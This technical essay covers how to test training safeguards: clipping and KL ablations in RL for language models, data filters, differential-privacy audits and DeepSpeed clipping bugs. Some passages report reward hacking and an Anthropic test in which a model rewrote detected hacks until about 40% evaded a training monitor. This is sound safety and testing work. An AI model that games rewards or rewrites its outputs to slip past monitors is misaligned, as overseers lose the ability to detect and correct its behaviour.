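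Adam largely cancels a constant factor on all gradients, so smaller advantages alone would not explain much. But the two methods also differ in how much relative weight they give to rare successes. A correct answer in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1 in GRPO and 0.5 in Dr. GRPO. The lone correct answer has 2.65 times that advantage in GRPO but only 1.75 times in Dr. GRPO. The greater weight on rare successes may be why GRPO depends more on clipping. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether Dr. GRPO would stay stable without clipping in longer runs or on other tasks.

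Their own safeguard discards answers to which the policy already assigns very high probability. As a control, they discarded the same share of answers at random, and training collapsed within 100 steps. They then applied the real rule only some of the time, and the less often they applied it, the earlier training failed. This graded response is better evidence than a single on/off comparison, because an unrelated difference between two runs would rarely produce it.

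### Whether one update per batch causes collapse

With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping cannot act. Here, Zhang and colleagues saw the Countdown policy improve at first, then drift far from the reference policy and collapse within 800 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also degraded sharply late in its run. Adding the weak KL penalty described earlier did not prevent the Countdown collapse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training collapsed because nothing limited the updates.

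However, the one-update runs also differed from the others in minibatch size and training length. To get one update from a batch of 128 prompts, Zhang and colleagues raised the minibatch from 64 prompts to 128, so each gradient averaged over 1,024 answers instead of 512. They also trained for 800 steps, compared with 300 or 500 in their main experiments with two updates. Larger minibatches normally make gradients less noisy, so minibatch size is unlikely to have caused the failure, but a run with 64 prompts per batch and one update would have ruled it out. The longer training is a more serious concern, because a two-update run might also have failed after step 500. A run with 16 updates per batch and working clipping remained stable for 800 steps, which partly eases that concern.

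A better-controlled comparison keeps the one-update configuration and adds a limit that can take effect. Zhang and colleagues did this with their likelihood rule, using the same minibatch size, and training stayed stable for the full 800 steps. Restricting the updates was therefore enough to prevent the collapse, but this doesn't show that clipping would have prevented it if it could have taken effect. The likelihood rule also discards badly scored answers that the policy was confident in, and training collapsed when the researchers kept those answers and discarded only well-scored ones.

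In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team, which had also developed GSPO, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that runs with one update per batch were the most stable. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,096 mathematics problems and varied the number of updates without changing the minibatch size, which stayed at 1,024 answers. Batches of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 answers gave one, two, four and eight updates.

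With two or four updates per batch, removing clipping made training collapse early. Removing Routing Replay had the same effect. This safeguard is for models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and it makes the training program reuse an earlier choice of subnetworks. With one update per batch, Routing Replay brought no benefit. An ablation run only at one update per batch would have made both safeguards look unnecessary, even though doubling the batch to give two updates would have made them necessary.

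The Qwen team's stable one-update runs used another safeguard, which multiplied each token's gradient by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. This corrects for numerical differences between the two programs. Without it, training collapsed rapidly and entropy dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues found a different correction dispensable. Their pipeline recomputed the old probabilities with the training program, so their ratio contained no information about the generating program.

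This suggests another explanation for the Countdown collapse. Like the Qwen team's failing variant, those runs lacked the factor that the team found essential. The Qwen team also subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Either difference could account for the conflicting results. Adding the missing factor to the Countdown run would test the first explanation. However, the factor is more important in the Qwen team's pipeline than it would be in many others, because the team generated text with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones.

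In a third comparison, Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (*It's Not You, It's Clipping*, 2026) trained small Qwen models on school and competition mathematics, either with clipping and reused data or with one update per batch. They tuned the settings for each method separately and ran each with three seeds and the same number of training tokens. One update per batch usually worked as well or better. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 78.4% with one update per batch and 70.3% with clipping.

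These scores come from the checkpoint that did best in validation, so a run that collapsed late could still have scored well. The one-update runs also trained on fresher data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping. In an exploratory run with a 7-billion-parameter model, one-update training scored 0% on competition problems, compared with 53.6% for clipping and 33.9% for the model before training. Dwyer and colleagues draw no conclusions from this run because it used only one seed.

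| One update per batch | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 3 billion parameters, Countdown | Collapse within 800 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues: same, with the likelihood rule | Stable for 800 steps |
| Zheng and colleagues: 30 billion parameters, with correction for the generating program | Most stable setting |
| Zheng and colleagues: same, without that correction | Rapid collapse |
| Dwyer and colleagues: 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, three seeds | Mostly as good as clipping, or better |
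| Dwyer and colleagues: 7 billion parameters, one seed | Complete collapse |

One update per batch is therefore not enough on its own to cause collapse. The rest of the configuration determines whether a pipeline needs a replacement for clipping.

### Clipping one token in a thousand

A safeguard that rarely acts can still have a large effect. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with and without clipping. Each answer earned a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it was correct. Clipping acted on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%, yet the policy's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

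Part of the reason is that clipping, as shown earlier, takes effect after a much smaller rise in probability for a rare token than for a common one. Over many updates, this favours text that the policy already prefers. Chen and colleagues also derive that, without clipping, random rewards raise the entropy of a two-option policy on average if one option has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it if the two are closer to even. Language models are often very confident about the next token, so rising entropy is plausible.

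Each clipping intervention was small. For settings like these, Chen and colleagues calculate that the unclipped objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the part that upper clipping removes. But coin-flip rewards push the policy equally in every direction, so most of their effect cancels over time, while the effect of clipping accumulates because it is always in the same direction.

Informative rewards do not cancel like this, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly clipping would affect entropy in normal training at a clip fraction of 0.1%. It does show that clipping can bind even when the clip fraction is that low. Clipping can also happen often and have little effect. In the GPT-2-type run described earlier, gradient-norm clipping acted on every batch and made almost no difference to the result.

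A run that is too short can make a safeguard look unnecessary. In the same study, Chen and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, without clipping. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply.

An experiment in *On the Theory and Practice of GRPO* (Pang and Jin, 2025) seems to point the other way. Pang and Jin argue that GRPO approximates the gradient at the old policy, and that this works because the old policy is never more than a few updates behind. To test this, they removed the importance ratio from DAPO and used the old policy's gradient for all four updates on each batch. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through roughly 17,000 mathematics problems. Performance did not drop significantly,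 and late in training it was slightly better than with the ratio.

Pang and Jin's result agrees with the Countdown ablation on the correction factor. Taken literally, their change also removes clipping, because the ratio is 1 when the gradient comes from the old policy. Training still did not collapse, possibly because the run was short. At 128 problems per batch, a single pass takes only about 140 batches. When Zhang and colleagues trained on Countdown with neither the ratio nor clipping, both runs collapsed after 120 to 180 steps. Pang and Jin's result supports the claim that a short run with four updates per batch can do without the ratio, but extending that claim to longer runs would require a run several times as long.

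### Earlier ablations of PPO

Researchers had found similar problems with robot-control policies before PPO became common in language-model training. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that the standard PPO code contained nine techniques besides the clipping rule, which many had credited for PPO's advantage over Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). The paper introducing PPO barely mentioned these nine techniques or left them out. Several were safeguards that limited changes to the value network's predictions, clipped rewards and observations, and capped the gradient norm at 0.5.

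Engstrom and colleagues switched four of the nine techniques on and off in all 16 combinations, on simulated humanoid and walking robots. For each combination, they tried a grid of learning rates and trained five seeds at each. Scaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and changing the initial weights all had significant effects. They do not list the fourth technique, a limit on value predictions, among those that did. They lacked the computing resources to include the other five techniques, so the ablation did not test gradient-norm clipping or the clipping of rewards and observations.

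The learning-rate grid matters because removing a safeguard at only one learning rate can give a misleading result. A safeguard that shortens updates may allow a higher learning rate, so removing it without retuning can make it look essential when a lower learning rate would have had the same effect. If the original learning rate was so low that the safeguard never acted, removing it can make it look unnecessary even though it might matter at a higher rate.

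Engstrom and colleagues then ran PPO without the additional techniques and TRPO with a selection of them, training at least 80 policies for each estimate. Adding or removing these techniques changed the final reward more than switching between PPO and TRPO did. They also found that, even with clipping, the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence stayed small. With the additional techniques, this divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell, but without them it kept rising.

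Much of the stability PPO is known for therefore came from parts of the code that few people were examining. An ablation that removes only the best-known safeguard can miss the safeguards that bind.

### Training with and without a data filter

Removing a pretraining data filter to test its effect requires training another model from scratch, so such experiments are rare. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether filtering out text on hazardous biology would keep a model from learning the subject, even if someone later tried to teach it.

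The simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Another version sent flagged documents from the final phase to a trained classifier, which returned many harmless ones to the training set. All models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those with filtered data repeated some documents to make up the difference. Otherwise, a filtered model might have learned less simply because it had trained on less text.

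O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. Such shortcuts help filtered and unfiltered models alike, which can hide the effect of a filter. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that scores each possible answer separately without showing the alternatives.

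The filter was clearly binding, since filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible choices. Their general knowledge and common-sense scores showed no apparent decline, so it is unlikely that the filter merely produced a weaker model. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, quickly lost its effect even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

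The filter had no such effect when the prompt included a passage containing the answer; filtered models then answered questions well. A filter's effect also depends on what it removes. Two other groups had found that filtering toxic or generally harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those projects and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to fine-tune toward harmful behaviour. They suspect that filters work for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn without specific knowledge. An ablation of one filter therefore doesn't show whether a filter on another subject works, even if both use the same code.

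The error bars in this study come from repeated attacks on the models, not from repeated pretraining. The difference between filtered and unfiltered models is large enough that another seed would probably not reverse it, but the comparison cannot measure small side effects reliably.

Filters inside reinforcement learning take less compute to test. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards prompts whose answers all earned the same reward and replaces them with prompts whose answers earned different rewards. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with and without this filter. The filter raised the training objective but not accuracy, so comparing only the objective would have been misleading. Accuracy was better without the filter after about 75 steps, and each step took over 25% longer with it.

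Lian also varied the strength of a KL penalty in GRPO, which is more informative than switching it off. Accuracy was highest with coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01. Weaker penalties did not improve it, and a coefficient of 0.04 made it significantly worse. An experimenter who compared only 0.04 with zero could have concluded that the penalty was harmful, and one who compared only 0.01 with zero could have concluded that it was harmless or useful.

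### Cost, seeds, scale and rare events

Ablations take a lot of compute. The Qwen team estimates 5 to 6 GPU hours for each gradient step of its 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, testing one safeguard with 1,000-step runs, using five seeds with the safeguard and five without, takes 50,000 to 60,000 GPU hours. Testing safeguards one at a time also misses cases where two protect against the same failure, because removing either one changes nothing even though removing both would ruin the run. Testing every combination of the nine techniques in the PPO code would take 512 runs, even with one seed per combination.

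Running only a few seeds leaves a lot of uncertainty about intermittent failures. If n runs without a safeguard all stay stable, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of collapse is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That bound is 63% for three runs and 26% for ten, and it takes 59 stable runs to bring it down to 5%. Observed collapses are more informative, particularly if every run without the safeguard fails and every run with it succeeds.

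Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Zhang and colleagues tested models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and say their findings still need to be verified on much larger models. One-update training mostly worked well in Dwyer and colleagues' smaller models, but not in their single 7-billion-parameter run. Developers can save compute without changing the model's size by branching from a checkpoint saved shortly before a safeguard acted, then continuing training once with the safeguard and once without it. This tests the effect of that intervention but not of earlier ones, which have already shaped the checkpoint.

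Safeguards against rare events are the hardest to test by removal. The OPEN-1B training run described earlier had a rule for skipping steps after an extreme gradient, and only two batches triggered it in about 81,000 steps. If such batches arrive at random at that rate, a run of 10,000 steps has a 78% chance of containing none. Removing the rule would then change nothing, whether it worked or not. A longer run helps only if the event happens, and developers would rather not wait for a corrupted batch or a leaked test set. They can instead create the event deliberately and check whether the safeguard catches it.

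## Tests that feed a safeguard the violation it should stop

If nothing reaches a safeguard's limit during a run, an ablation gives the same result whether the safeguard works or is broken, and the log often looks the same too. A derivation does not reveal a misplaced call or a wrong file path. Telling the two cases apart requires injecting a violation, which only a working safeguard will act on.

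Passing such a test shows that a safeguard can act, but not that it binds, since a real run may never produce the violation. Each test also needs a control, a harmless case that the safeguard must let through, because a broken clipping routine that zeroed every gradient would pass any test that checked only for zeros.

### Ratios, norms and penalties

To test ratio clipping, a developer can take one token from a batch, lower its stored log-probability by log 1.5 (about 0.405) so that its importance ratio becomes 1.5, and give it an advantage of 1. With an upper limit of 1.2, the derivative of the objective with respect to that token's log-probability must be exactly zero. The weight gradient can't be used for this check because every other token in the batch contributes to it. The KL term must be off because it adds its own gradient. As controls, a ratio of 1.1 with the same advantage must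 give a derivative of 1.1, and a ratio of 1.5 with an advantage of −1 must give −1.5.

A pipeline that makes one update per batch can pass this test even though clipping never acts in its real runs. The altered log-probability imitates the effect of a policy that has moved too far, which never appears in that pipeline. A second test should therefore actually move the policy. In a throwaway run, the developer raises the learning rate a thousandfold for a few updates and measures how much the probabilities of fixed answers change. If they change severalfold while the count of clipped tokens stays at zero, clipping does not work in that configuration.

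To test gradient-norm clipping, the developer multiplies the loss by 1,000. A gradient of length 0.4 then has length 400, and if the threshold is 1, the optimizer must receive a gradient of length 1, up to rounding. When several devices each hold a part of the gradient, they must all compute the same combined length and apply the same factor. If eight devices each clip their own part to length 1, the whole gradient has length √8, or about 2.8. The developer has to measure the gradient right before the optimizer step, because the program may rescale it after clipping. Programs that train in certain 16-bit formats multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, and later divide the gradient by the same factor. If the code clips before this division and the factor is 65,536, the optimizer receives a gradient of length about 0.000015.

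The loss curve can't replace a direct measurement of whether clipping is working. Adam almost completely cancels a constant factor in the loss, so a run with every loss multiplied by 1,000 looks much the same with or without clipping.

Measuring the wrong quantity can also produce a false alarm. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient clipping is not working properly*, a user had set the threshold to 1 but saw logged gradients between −300,000 and 300,000. Asked to print the largest values before and after clipping, the user ran code that printed the weights. Clipping doesn't change the weights, so the two lists were identical, which seemed to confirm the fault. The gradients turned out to be fine, and the user concluded that the logging tool had probably recorded them before clipping.

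A KL penalty has no limit to exceed, so the test checks whether the penalty reduces the divergence. The developer moves the policy away from the reference, for example by fine-tuning it briefly on unrelated text, then sets every reward to zero and resumes training. The divergence falls if the penalty works and stays roughly constant in a control run with β = 0. The policy has to start away from the reference because the correct gradient is zero when the two are equal. Tang and Munos ran a test of this kind with 100 actions, and the differentiated log-ratio failed it.

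The penalty's strength has little effect on how fast the policy returns in this test. Without a competing reward, Adam moves the weights at about the same speed for β = 0.001 as for β = 1. If a GRPO pipeline puts the penalty in the reward, β cancels before Adam's update, when the code divides by the group's standard deviation. A penalty can therefore pass the test and still be far too weak to hold back a policy that is rewarded for drifting.

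### Marked documents

To test a data filter, a developer writes a document that the filter should remove, adds a unique random string to it, and places it in the raw data before the first processing step. The string must be missing from the final training shards, which are the files the trainer reads. Shards usually store token numbers, so the developer has to decode them before searching for the string. Checking only the filter's output would not reveal that the trainer reads the unfiltered copy. A second, harmless document with a different string must reach the shards. If it is missing too, some step may have dropped the whole source file.

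Some test sets permanently carry a marker of this kind, called a canary string. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes using canary strings to keep public alignment test sets out of the training data. A thorough test of a canary filter would plant one document with the string and another with the same questions but no string. Someone who copies the questions onto a web page may leave the string out, and a filter that searches only for the string would miss that copy.

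### Changing only the chain of thought

A rule that hides the chain of thought from the reward function needs a different test, because every trajectory (the full record of one attempt at a task) already contains the forbidden text. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about incidents in which reward code received the chain of thought, proposes one that can run at scale. The developer samples random trajectories, changes only the chain of thought, and scores them again. If the reward function never receives the chain of thought, the change cannot affect the score.

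When an exact program computes the reward, any difference counts as a finding. A language model grader may score the same text differently each time, so the developer first scores unchanged trajectories twice to measure this noise. Suppose two scores of the same trajectory typically differ by 0.07. Over 200 trajectories, the average difference then has a standard error of about 0.005, so an average shift of 0.02 stands out. The comparison should cover both the average difference and the typical size of a difference, because an average can hide an effect. If the new reasoning raises half of the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average shift is zero, but the typical size of a difference rises from 0.07 to about 0.21.

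The test result depends heavily on the edit. A checker that searches the whole text for the first boxed answer ignores most changes to the reasoning but reacts to a wrong boxed answer inserted there. A language-model grader is more likely to react to a sentence admitting that the solution cheats than to a paraphrase. If the pipeline deliberately penalizes length, the edited text has to be as long as the original.

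Redwood Research speculates that this kind of exposure happens when many groups write training environments (tasks with their own reward code) in parallel and any of them can make the mistake. That is a reason to test some trajectories from every environment, since a purely random sample can miss a small environment. Redwood also suggests reading a random sample of the exact inputs to the reward function. Reading is slower than testing, but it reveals exposed reasoning even where the score doesn't depend on that reasoning.

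If no score moves by more than the noise, the tested reward functions probably ignored the edited text. Training may still have shaped the chain of thought in other ways. Anthropic reports that it used filters that could see the chain of thought to select some of its supervised fine-tuning data from transcripts of earlier models, and a test of the reward function would not detect that influence. Redwood Research suspects that pressure on the output has a larger influence, because it carries over to the reasoning in models that don't sharply separate the two. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

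A positive result is also limited, because it proves that training was exposed to the violation but not that the exposure did damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss in how well its models' reasoning could be monitored, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

### A clipping rule with a proof

Researchers have taken injected violations furthest in differential privacy, where the safeguard comes with a number that a test can contradict. Differential privacy limits how much one record can influence a trained model. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

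P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

The second parameter, δ, is tiny, often 0.00001. Ignoring δ, a single record can make a result at most about 1.23 times as likely when ε = 0.21, and almost 3,000 times as likely when ε = 8.

DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training, computes a separate gradient for each example, clips it by shortening it to length c if it is longer, sums the results, and adds random noise with a standard deviation proportional to c. The privacy guarantee depends on the clipping because it limits how far one example can shift the sum to c, and the noise is large enough to hide a shift of that size. If the clipping fails, or if the code scales the noise to the wrong limit, the privacy proof no longer applies to the program. The program still runs, and the model may become more accurate because it trains with less noise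 than it should.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes the proof as an upper bound on the privacy parameters and an audit as an empirical lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the analysis or the code contains an error. To get the lower bound, auditors add a marked example, called a canary, to the training data of some models and leave it out of others. They then guess from each finished model whether it was trained on the canary. The guarantee limits the rate of correct "yes" guesses to at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, again apart from δ.

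Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used such an audit to expose a faulty implementation of backpropagation clipping, a method that clips signals inside each layer of the network instead of the finished gradients. The open-source code reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21, a thirtyfold improvement on the state of the art. The auditors trained 100,000 models with a canary, a mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained on the canary whenever its loss on that image was below 2.64. Of these guesses, 4,922 were correct and 174 were false, a ratio of 28, when an ε of 0.21 would allow only about 1.23. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79.

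The noise was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The code averaged the loss over the batch, which divided each example's error signal by 4,096 before clipping. It then divided by the batch size again when calculating how much noise to add. Clipping the divided signal at 0.01 is equivalent to clipping the original at about 41. With this loss, the length of one example's error signal at the output layer never exceeds √2, so clipping could never take effect at that layer.

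Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, instead of 200,000, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor. They also give a check that needs only a single gradient. If one example can contribute at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples can be no longer than B·s. The original code failed this check. With the correct value of s it passed, but the additional noise made the model significantly less accurate.

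The auditors had tried 25 images in a preliminary round and picked the one that leaked most. They discarded the models from that round so that the selection could not bias the result. They note that a failed attempt would not have confirmed the guarantee, because the guarantee covers every possible example, not only the one they chose.

### What newer audits can and cannot detect

Training hundreds of models is infeasible for large systems. Steinke and colleagues reduced the number to one by creating many canaries and flipping a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. If δ is negligible, each guess about whether a canary was included is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. More correct guesses than chance allows at that rate contradict the claimed ε. On an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4, they obtained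 a lower bound on ε of 1.8.

Part of that gap is unavoidable with a single run. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows this with three algorithms that offer no privacy guarantee but leave the auditor guessing at close to chance. One publishes a single record picked at random, which reveals nothing about nearly all the canaries. Another publishes the entire dataset, but so rarely that a single run will probably miss it. The third publishes only whether the number of ones among its input bits is odd or even. An attacker who knew all the other bits could work out the last one, but an auditor who has randomized all of them learns nothing about any individual bit. Keinan and colleagues consider such interference between canaries the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run.

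In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three auditing methods on a DP-SGD program with a claimed ε of 8. They planted three errors in the program, modelled on documented failures, and ran every method on each version. Their own method keeps each canary's score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. One of the other two, by Mahloujifar and colleagues, refines the guessing approach. An audit detects the error if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

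| Planted error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise scaled to half the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as the noise allows for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate in the accounts | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

A developer who audited the second version with the oldest method would have seen a bound of 5.5, well below the claim, while the true value was 22. The newest method caught all three errors, but it assumes that the canaries' scores follow a normal distribution. The scores stayed normal under these errors but might not under others. The method also requires access to the gradients during training, which an outside auditor rarely has.

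Other tests aim to find violations sooner. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that accumulates evidence during training and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. On a program without working privacy protection, the test rejected a claimed per-step ε of 0.01 after 60 observations on average. It needs far more data when the ε under test is above about 0.6. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) combines early stopping with many canaries in one run and finds that larger violations take less time to detect.

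Better canaries also raise the bounds, but often leave them far below the claimed ε. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), optimizer-designed canaries raised the average lower bound from 0.15 to 0.39 in one set of runs with a claimed ε of 8. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports bounds close to zero for every type of canary at ε = 1. An audit that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence that the program works as claimed when the claimed privacy is strongest.

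*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses almost no statistics. The test runs a program on one dataset and records what each noise-adding step returns. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, and makes each noise-adding step return its recorded value. Everything outside those steps must be identical in both runs, and the inputs to the steps may differ by no more than the declared limit. Like the edit to the chain of thought, this changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so any other difference points to a leak.

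The method found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One function cleaned its data, stored the result under a new name and then computed with the original, so nothing limited a single extreme value. This is the same fault as a data filter whose output the trainer never reads. In another library, one combination of settings reduced the noise scale to zero. Because the test compares the program step by step, it also shows where the violation occurs, which an audit of the finished model cannot do.

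### Known bad data for a training monitor

A monitor that searches training data for misbehaviour has no sharp limit such as c or ε, so a test of it measures recall, the share of known bad cases that it catches. In April 2026, Anthropic measured recall for a key component of the system that monitors its reinforcement learning runs. It tested the component on realistic reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended) and on datasets that earlier research had linked to broader misbehaviour. The component reliably detected all of the datasets. It also flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that the system would rate them as severe issues if they appeared in training.

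The 90% is a share of hack types, not of episodes, and it depends on which types were selected for testing. If the missed types are the common ones in real training, the monitor could miss most of the reward hacking. Anthropic doesn't report the number of hacks tested with the percentage, so its statistical uncertainty is unknown. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

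To make the test harder, Anthropic had its model rewrite detected examples so they would attract less attention. None fell below the threshold for a severe issue after one attempt each, but about 40% did when the model could try repeatedly and see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

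### Untested violations and untested paths

A test that injects violations covers only the ones someone thought to inject. Cebere and colleagues found that many privacy libraries mishandle NaN, the value that computers return for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check of the form "if the value is above the limit, reduce it" lets NaN pass. A routine that limits the gradient norm this way also lets NaN through, and multiplying the loss by 1,000 will normally not reveal the fault. Such tests can also miss faults in code that rarely runs. Cebere and colleagues say a successful audit is evidence only for the datasets and execution paths it exercised.

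The test must also run on the code, configuration and machines that train the real model. A separate test of the loss function can pass while the configuration selects another loss. A copy of the data pipeline may have the correct path to the blocklist when the original doesn't. Errors in combining gradients across devices cannot appear on a single device. Cebere and colleagues' own tool doesn't cover training across many machines, because it has to replay the program's random numbers exactly, and synchronizing them between machines is difficult. Similarly, Anthropic clarified three days after publication that its recall figure came from a test of one key component and not the full monitoring system, so the figure doesn't show whether every episode reaches that component or whether anyone receives its alerts.

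To test a safeguard on the update, developers can start the production launch script from a copy of a recent checkpoint, with the usual number of devices, inject the violation for a few steps, and discard the resulting weights. Tests of data filters are harder to isolate from the real run, because the marked documents have to be in the same files as the real training data. Their text should be harmless to learn, since a filter that fails the test will leave them in the training set.

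## Reported cases of safeguards that were silently inactive

Incident reports show what happened when nobody tested a safeguard by injecting violations. The cases below come from open-source repositories, where contributors describe defects when they fix them, and from AI companies' disclosures of mistakes in their own training runs.

### Gradients lost on the way to the optimizer

DeepSpeed is an open-source library for training large models across many processors. Its offloading option saves memory on the graphics processors by keeping the optimizer's data in main memory. Many training programs also process each batch in micro-steps, because a large batch doesn't fit on a processor, and add up the gradients before making a single update. When a program does both, DeepSpeed should copy the gradient of the first micro-step into a buffer in main memory and add each later gradient to it.

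DeepSpeed's gradient accumulation with CPU offloading originally copied gradients at the wrong moments because it reset a counter incorrectly. According to *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, DeepSpeed started counting micro-steps at 0 but later reset the counter to −1. With four micro-steps per update, it counted from 1 to 4 for the first update and from 0 to 3 for all later ones. The contributors aligned the counter, but their fix introduced another defect. As *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* explains, DeepSpeed then passed on only the first micro-step's gradient, which made the gradient norm too small.

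Suppose each of four micro-steps contributes a quarter of the gradient, but only the first part is used, so three quarters of the batch have no influence on the update. If the four parts point the same way and the full gradient has length 2, the first part has length 0.5. A clipping threshold of 1 should halve the full gradient, but it leaves the first part unchanged. If the parts are mostly noise and point in unrelated directions, the first part is half as long as the full gradient.

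The clipping routine worked throughout. It computed the correct norm of the gradient it received, and a developer who multiplied the loss by 1,000 would have seen it scale that gradient down to the threshold. The fault was in an earlier step, so testing the clipping call would not have revealed it.

The defect stayed in the library for about a year or longer, although someone had pointed it out in a comment on the change that introduced it. The contributor Alexis Limozin demonstrated it by comparing four versions of the same fine-tuning run: offloading with the defect, offloading with the fix, DeepSpeed without offloading, and verl with a different distributed optimizer. The gradient norm matched across the last three and was far lower in the first. Limozin also plotted a difference in the loss, but for only one set-up, so the harm to other people's models is unknown.

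A related defect in DeepSpeed's offloading code kept only the last gradient when a program computed several per update without declaring them as micro-steps. The code skipped the step that stores intermediate gradients, then overwrote its buffer with the final one. Sung Hyun Cho measured the error in DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*. In a small three-layer network with four gradients per update and a learning rate of 0.001, at least one weight differed by 0.002 from its value in a run without offloading. After the fix, the largest difference was below 0.00000001.

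Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the comparison covers a single step, a gap of twice the learning rate means that a weight moved in the wrong direction. Cho's repair came with automated tests that compare offloaded training with ordinary training, including one that checks that Limozin's defect has not returned.

### An infinite norm that became undefined

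The next DeepSpeed defect was in the clipping code itself. A gradient norm can be infinite if an entry is infinite or if its square is too large for the number format. Release 0.10.3 replaced an infinite or undefined norm with −1 before clipping. A later change tried to do the same with arithmetic instead of a condition:

norm ← flag · (−1) + (1 − flag) · norm

The flag is 1 if the norm is infinite or NaN (undefined), and 0 otherwise. For an ordinary norm, the formula returns the norm. For an infinite norm, the second term is 0 · ∞, which computers evaluate as NaN, so the sum is NaN. The program then divides every gradient entry by a number derived from this result, so every entry becomes NaN too.

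The defect was still present in release 0.16.4. It came to light through a user's report that both the gradient norm and the loss had turned into NaN. In DeepSpeed's *Fix issue #5242 grad_norm and loss is nan*, the contributor included a short program that compares the old code, the defective code, PyTorch's standard routine and the repair. With a threshold of 1, the four versions multiply the gradient by these factors:

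| Gradient norm | Release 0.10.3 | Release 0.16.4 | PyTorch | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Infinite | 1 | NaN | 0 | 1 |
| NaN | 1 | NaN | NaN | 1 |

The repair restores the old behaviour, but a factor of 1 leaves the gradient unclipped. If all entries are finite and only the sum of their squares overflows, PyTorch's routine reduces the gradient to zero, while DeepSpeed's passes the enormous gradient to the optimizer unchanged. Clipping in DeepSpeed therefore no longer spreads NaN, but it still doesn't limit the most extreme gradients. A separate check has to skip the update in those cases.

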